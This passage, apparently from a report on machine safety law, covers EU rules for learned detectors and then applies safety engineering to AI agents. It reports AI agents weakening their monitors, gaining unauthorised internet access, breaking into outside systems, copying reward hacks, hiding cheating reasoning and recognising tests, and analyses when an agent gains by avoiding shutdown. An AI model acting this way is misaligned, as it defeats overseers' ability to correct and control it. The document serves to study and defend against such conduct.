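One route is type examination, in which the notified body examines the design and a sample. The certificate lasts at most five years from its date of issue, even if that is before January 2027. The manufacturer has to report changes that may affect compliance and get additional approval for each one. A detector retrained monthly would go through 60 versions in five years, and the type-examination rules have no procedure for approving them in advance. Another route, full quality assurance, may suit frequent updates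 better because the notified body assesses the manufacturer's system for designing and checking its products.

### What "self-evolving" means

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A broad reading covers any component that got its behaviour from training, even if the supplier froze that behaviour before delivery. A narrow reading covers only components that can keep learning.

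Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, supports the broad reading and applies it even to frozen networks trained by reinforcement learning. It argues that a network's unpredictability comes from its training, whether or not training continues. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would gain from this reading, but the recitals give the reading some support because they justify outside assessment by features such as dependence on data and opacity, which frozen networks also have.

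The narrow reading fits the Regulation's wording better. A frozen network does not evolve by itself, because somebody has to retrain it. The Regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour during its life. One recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network is incapable of learning or evolving, but it arguably fails the second condition, since nobody programmed its rules.

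The dispute currently makes little difference for a learned detector sold as a separate device, which needs a notified body on either reading. Devices that detect people are also in Part B of Annex I. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirmed in draft minutes that Part B manufacturers may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has recognised as a way to comply with the law. In August there were none for AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

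Which reading applies matters more for a frozen detector that the integrator builds into the cell and never sells separately. Under the broad reading, a notified body has to assess it, while under the narrow one the integrator can probably assess it alone.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation may help, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed four chapters on 5 November. The guide's editors had not yet agreed on the part about AI safety functions. Until someone settles the question, an integrator who wants to use a learned detector in a safety function should plan for assessment by a notified body, because finding out after installation that it is required would cost far more.

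### Limits, records and correction

Annex III of the Regulation sets the requirements a machine must meet, regardless of who assesses it. The table lists those most relevant to learning and updates.

| Duty | Applies to | In the pallet cell |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules if this could be hazardous, even while it learns | All machines | The planner cannot raise the arm's speed limit |
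| Log interventions and uploaded versions of safety software for five years | All machines | Each new detector leaves a dated entry |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy | The runtime monitor keeps the arm inside its boundary |
| Keep data on safety-related decisions for one year | The same machines, if their safety systems rely on software | The detector stores what led it to stop the arm or not |
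| Allow people to correct the machine at all times, to keep it safe | Self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy | A technician can stop the learning or restore a tested version |

The duties to stay within limits and to allow correction apply to the control system as a whole, so on the broad reading they would cover the grasp planner, even though it does not need assessment by a notified body.

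The manufacturer has to provide the records only to show compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This rule gives an injured worker or a safety representative no right to see them. The warehouse should ask for access in its contract with the supplier, because it needs the same data to investigate near misses.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also due to apply to learned safety components in machines. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including rules on training data, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. On 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery to a part of the Act to which most of these duties do not apply directly.

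The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the main law gives it. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, a manufacturer's system can be presumed to comply if the manufacturer follows the relevant AI Act standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standards, notes that lawmakers received this change at short notice and that it remained contentious for a long time.

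Industry argued that the two laws duplicated work. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer might have had to assess an AI component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. One set of rules should also reduce conflicting interpretations. But the claim of two separate assessments is probably overstated, because the AI Act already made its requirements part of the existing assessment for such products, and the notified bodies' guidance did not require a machinery assessor to obtain full status as an AI assessor. The manufacturer would still have had to meet and document two overlapping sets of requirements.

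The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that the change leaves a gap until the new rules arrive, and that standards cannot create protections missing from the law. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The current definition of "safety component" covers such brakes because it includes systems meant to prevent injury and systems whose failure endangers people, but the confederation fears that a narrower definition could exclude them in future.

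The unions' concern about the transfer is reasonable, but the transfer is not the only cause of the gap. The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all the products concerned from August 2027 to August 2028, so machinery would have waited until then even without the transfer. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on limits, records and correction apply in the meantime. The risk is greater after August 2028, because the AI Act's duties will not automatically fill the gap if the Commission is late or leaves something out.

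The dispute over "self-evolving" could also reduce what the new rules cover. The AI Act treats a safety component in a product as high-risk only if the law requires an outside assessment, and the delegated acts will cover only high-risk systems. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, to mean only systems that keep learning in use, a detector that is built into a machine and no longer learns might not need assessment by a notified body or have to meet the new AI requirements, although it could miss a crouching person just as easily as one that keeps learning.

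### The position in the United States

The United States has no comparable approval for industrial machines before sale. OSHA regulates employers, so an American warehouse can generally install a retrained detector without asking a public authority, but the warehouse is responsible if the update leaves workers exposed to a serious hazard. The FDA's advance approval of changes applies only to medical devices. A warehouse that wants an independent check on each new version therefore has to arrange one itself, most easily by requiring it in the supplier's contract.

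## Applying machine safety practice to AI agents

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans a task, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and acts on the results with little supervision. Suppose an agent maintains the warehouse's fleet software. It reads the trucks' logs, edits the code that plans their routes and installs each new version. It cannot crush anyone itself, but it can send more trucks past a doorway. If its account permits, it can also edit the software that monitors it, as if the pallet arm could rewire its own gate switch.

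### Why the same methods might work

Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, and that many accidents happen without any part failing. The Therac-25 overdoses were accidents of this kind, and an accident caused by the fleet agent would be too. Trucks can follow a new route plan exactly and still drive through a crossing where people walk.

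Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, drew seven lessons for AI from this tradition in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). On this view, a better model does not by itself make a warehouse safer, because whether a bad route injures someone also depends on the trucks' scanners, who reviews the agent's changes and how much time the reviewer has.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf objects that AI developers often judge safety by whether a model follows human intentions. Khlaaf argues that engineers can assess risk only for a defined use, and proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. This is a written description of the conditions in which a system may operate, and it serves the same purpose as ISO's limits of the machine. For the fleet agent, it might allow changes to routes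 and priorities but not to speed limits or the trucks' own software.

For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who work on machine learning for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. The researchers concluded that both methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. Because the study relied on first reactions, it cannot show whether the methods prevent harm.

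In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an advanced AI system described by Tomek Korbak and colleagues. Their paper sketched an argument that a company could safely use an agent internally even if the agent might try to leak confidential data. Mylius analyzed how people and software control the agent and found causes of hazards that a less structured search might miss. He analyzed only a scenario on paper, so his results are weak evidence that STPA would find more hazards in a running system than experienced engineers would.

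The same routine works for the fleet agent. One command to analyse is the order to stop it:

| How the stop order goes wrong | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The person who sees the alert assumes that the agent will stop automatically |
| Someone gives it at a dangerous moment | Half the trucks have the new priority rules and half have the old ones |
| It comes too late | The agent has already changed other systems |
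| Someone lifts it too soon | The agent restarts before anyone knows what it changed |

None of these entries requires a failure rate or a theory of how the model works.

### Why they might not

The most basic objection is that nobody can list an agent's tasks. The pallet arm lifts boxes, but a manager could ask the fleet agent to shorten routes one day and to find out why a supplier's invoice is wrong the next. Khlaaf proposes restricting the agent to a defined use, which suits a warehouse but would remove much of the value of an agent sold as a general assistant.

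Failure rates are also unknown, though for a different reason than with the gate. To show with 95% confidence that an agent does something harmful in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tasks without a harmful action. They can run thousands of copies at once, so they might finish in a day. But the result applies only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the agent behaves the same way in both. Unlike a gate switch, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists among its limitations that models may do this more often than the company believes.

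The hardest problem is that an agent may work against its safeguards. The reliability calculation treats a fault that appears once in ten million hours as negligible, because a contactor cannot seek it out. A capable agent trying to finish a blocked task might search for that fault. Engineers who protect machines from cyberattacks already plan for an intelligent opponent, and some AI researchers now do the same. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested their safeguards on the assumption that the model was trying to get past them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out of its containment. Such tests find gaps that a random test would miss, but a failed attack shows only that one attacker found no gap in the time it had.

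### How long it takes to stop an agent

OpenAI also reports that a central service called Control Room can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of receiving the order. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job has an identity number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still authorised. If someone has stopped the job, that software refuses the request. It also refuses every request if Control Room fails, so a fault has the same effect as a stop, like a cut wire in the gate circuit. OpenAI kept the check out of the jobs' own code because researchers change that code too often for it to hold a critical safeguard.

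An incident in September 2026 showed the need for this, when a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

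The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. The whole response time should count, as it does in the distance formula for a light curtain, which uses the time from the first broken beam to standstill. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

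| Stage | Time allowed | Commands from 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| The system issues an alert | 30 minutes | 36,000 |
| People decide | 30 minutes | 36,000 |
| Output ends | 35 seconds | 700 |

The last column assumes that each agent issues a command every five seconds. OpenAI is working to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but on this path that would save less than 1% of the total. Faster alerts would save far more time, as would letting the monitoring system send the stop order itself, which Control Room allows. The rule that staff must pause when in doubt is a good one, because indecision then leads to a stop.

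Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge how reliable the stop is. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and no count of stopped jobs or false alarms. OpenAI replayed the records of a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in, which would have left ample time for all three stages. However, OpenAI built the monitoring after studying that incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

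### What the safe state is

The pallet arm is safe once it has stopped, lost power and put down its load. An agent that can no longer produce output resembles an arm without power, but actions it has already started may continue. CIOL points out that even the research process around a stopped model may keep running. This remaining activity resembles the stored energy that a technician has to release after isolating a machine.

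| What the stopped fleet agent leaves behind | How to make it safe |
|---|---|
| A half-installed route plan | Ordinary software restores the last complete version |
| A command scheduled for midnight | The scheduler cancels everything the job created |
| Instructions to another agent | The stop also covers the jobs that received them |
| A temporary password | The password expires unless a separate service renews it |
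| Confidential data sent to an outside address | Nobody can undo this, so a person has to approve it beforehand |

The agent should not do this cleanup itself. The warehouse could let it finish installing a file, as long as ordinary software ends its access after a fixed delay, just as a safety timer cuts power in a category 1 stop.

The last row of the table matters most, because no stop is fast enough for an irreversible action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million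 records and had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely. When a case is found this late, a stop is no longer useful, so the outcome depends on which permissions the agent had and whether anyone kept a complete record.

### When models check other models

Few people could read everything that 100 agents do, so companies use models to monitor models. In OpenAI's arrangement, as Business Today describes it, probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole record.

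Several layers do not necessarily make several channels. Help Net Security describes the probes as escalating concerns to the automated investigators, so the investigators may never examine a problem that the probes miss. Suppose that each of two layers independently catches 95% of the problems it examines. Together they miss one problem in 400 if both examine everything, but nearly one in ten if the second examines only what the first has flagged. The second arrangement reduces false alarms but detects fewer problems than a single layer would.

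Even layers that examine everything may fail together, as two contactors can in a power surge. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how independent agents remain when they share their work. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. The rule was broken by 7% of agents working alone and 94% of agents that saw a teammate's forbidden solution marked "accepted" in a shared record.

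This weakens redundancy. By a rough calculation, two independent agents that each break the rule 7% of the time would both break it in about one case in 200. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted work and copies it 94% of the time, both would break the rule in about one case in 15. That 94% overlap is far above the 10% at which Hauke and colleagues considered a second channel almost useless.

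In one of the study's experiments, a reviewer running the same model as the workers approved only one of 172 forbidden solutions, so the study does not prove that a model cannot check another copy of itself. Yet 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the solution broke the rule too, although nearly all the solutions were labelled "rejected". Because the fault spread through the shared record, Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the spread. A warehouse could take that precaution now, since it requires little effort.

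Other results also point to practical measures:

| Measure | Agents that broke the rule without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One warning from an honest agent, before any acceptance | 61 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Two warnings | 61 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

When a warning came after the record had marked the solution as accepted, 82% of agents still broke the rule. Giving the next problem to a fresh agent worked better. Agents that had seen an accepted violation broke the rule on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents that received only the earlier agents' written notes broke it 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate for agents that had started with an empty record.

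About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a rule-breaking neighbour broke the rule, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. These rates therefore can't be used to predict what the fleet agent would do. The controlled comparisons are still strong evidence that a shared record can destroy independence.

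Using a different model may help, just as the common-cause checklist favors using different technologies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted violation. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied such solutions far more often than an OpenAI model did, so choosing a model by brand is not a safeguard. An ordinary program that compares each new speed limit with a fixed maximum is a better second channel, because nothing in the agents' record can influence it.

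### Keeping safeguards out of the agent's reach

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them. As with human workers, it makes sense to remove an agent's reason for defeating a safeguard before making the safeguard harder to defeat. Honest instructions help, but like warning signs, they are not reliable. In Vaid's experiments, a note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in one model, but only from 95% to 81% in another.

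Physical separation protects the pallet cell's gate, because the planner has no connection to the contactors. For an agent that edits code, the nearest equivalent is an account without permission to change the monitor, its settings or its records. The monitor should run on a separate machine, and only a person with different credentials should be able to change it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' activity where nobody can overwrite them.

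The warehouse also has to detect a monitor that still runs but no longer catches forbidden behaviour. A time-out detects a monitor that has stopped reporting, but one that reports "no concerns" all day may be working or disabled. The safety PLC checks for a similar fault by sending test pulses through the gate's wiring. The warehouse can send the monitor harmless examples of forbidden behaviour at random times and stop the agent if no alarm follows.

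### When a machine has reason to accept a stop

A contactor cuts power to a robot arm regardless of what the arm's planner calculates. Machine builders never had to ask whether a machine would gain by letting people stop it, but this question arises for an agent that reasons about its own shutdown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

The machine in the game wants whatever the person wants but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth:

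(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2

If the person judges correctly, they allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring is worth:

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The machine gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person, because the person has information the machine lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

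Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| Chance that the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
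| 99% | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

With these payoffs, a machine that rates the action as probably good gains by deferring only if the person's error rate is lower than the machine's own estimated chance of being wrong. A machine that is 99% certain does not gain by deferring to a person who errs one time in 20. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a person who is never wrong.

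The danger is a machine that is wrongly certain. If it estimates a 99% chance that an action is good when the true chance is 60%, it will ignore a person who errs 5% of the time. It then scores 2 on average, when deferring would have scored 5.5. The off switch is meant to protect people from this kind of mistake, but a machine that makes the mistake loses its incentive to accept being switched off.

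The person's judgement may also depend on what the machine reveals. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, even a machine that shares a rational person's goals may do best by sometimes avoiding shutdown. These results concern ideal decision-makers, and nobody has shown that language models weigh their options this way. They are still a good reason to want uncertainty in an agent, but they don't justify leaving out the external stop, which works even when the agent would gain by continuing.

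### Learning from being interrupted

An agent that learns may change its behaviour because people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, people stop the robot outdoors and carry it in. If sorting earns 6 points, fetching earns 10, and it rains half the time, fetching earns only 5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its owners still want the boxes from outside.

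Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement for the robot's choices, and to make the robot learn as if it would not happen again. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, already learns this way in the long run, provided that interruptions still leave the robot able to explore. Q-learning values each step by the best step that could follow it, even if people forced a different one. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the step that actually followed, so Orseau and Armstrong had to modify it.

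Their proofs cover what a machine learns from interruptions, but not an agent that already knows about the off switch and plans around it. They are still relevant to training, which is where OpenAI uses Control Room. If a stopped job counts as a failure, training rewards the agent for avoiding stops, whether by behaving well or by escaping notice. Discarding stopped jobs has a similar weakness, because the remaining jobs include the violations nobody caught.

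There is some evidence that this happens. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which developers made a monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines accordingly advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

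### Safety cases in industry and at AI companies

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case, which HSE must accept before a platform can operate. AI companies have started writing similar documents, but mostly decide for themselves whether they are good enough. Raj reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. The company also calls safety cases an aspiration and, according to The Indian Express, acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

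Anthropic's August report makes eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models, which act on aims their developers did not intend, is low. For example, it claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned. The report has the structure of a safety case and states its limitations openly. But its headline claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" where the gate's documents would give a failure rate. It also includes a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent.

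Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

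In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another section, which covered models that automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on other evidence, such as its own tests.

A weak argument can be dangerous even when its conclusion is correct. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been in service for decades. Anthropic also cites past experience with earlier models in its argument, but it provides other evidence as well.

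The outside checks are also weaker than HSE's. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. For a November review of the research section, METR had extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. This is a considerable improvement, but METR still cannot stop a model from going into use.

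The argument that an AI agent is safe because its capabilities are limited resembles the lower requirement for small, weak robots in ISO 10218. It can be sound, but it no longer holds once the machine becomes more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July. A safety case that depends on limited capability therefore has to specify the test result that would invalidate it, and the company needs stronger safeguards ready before a model reaches that result.
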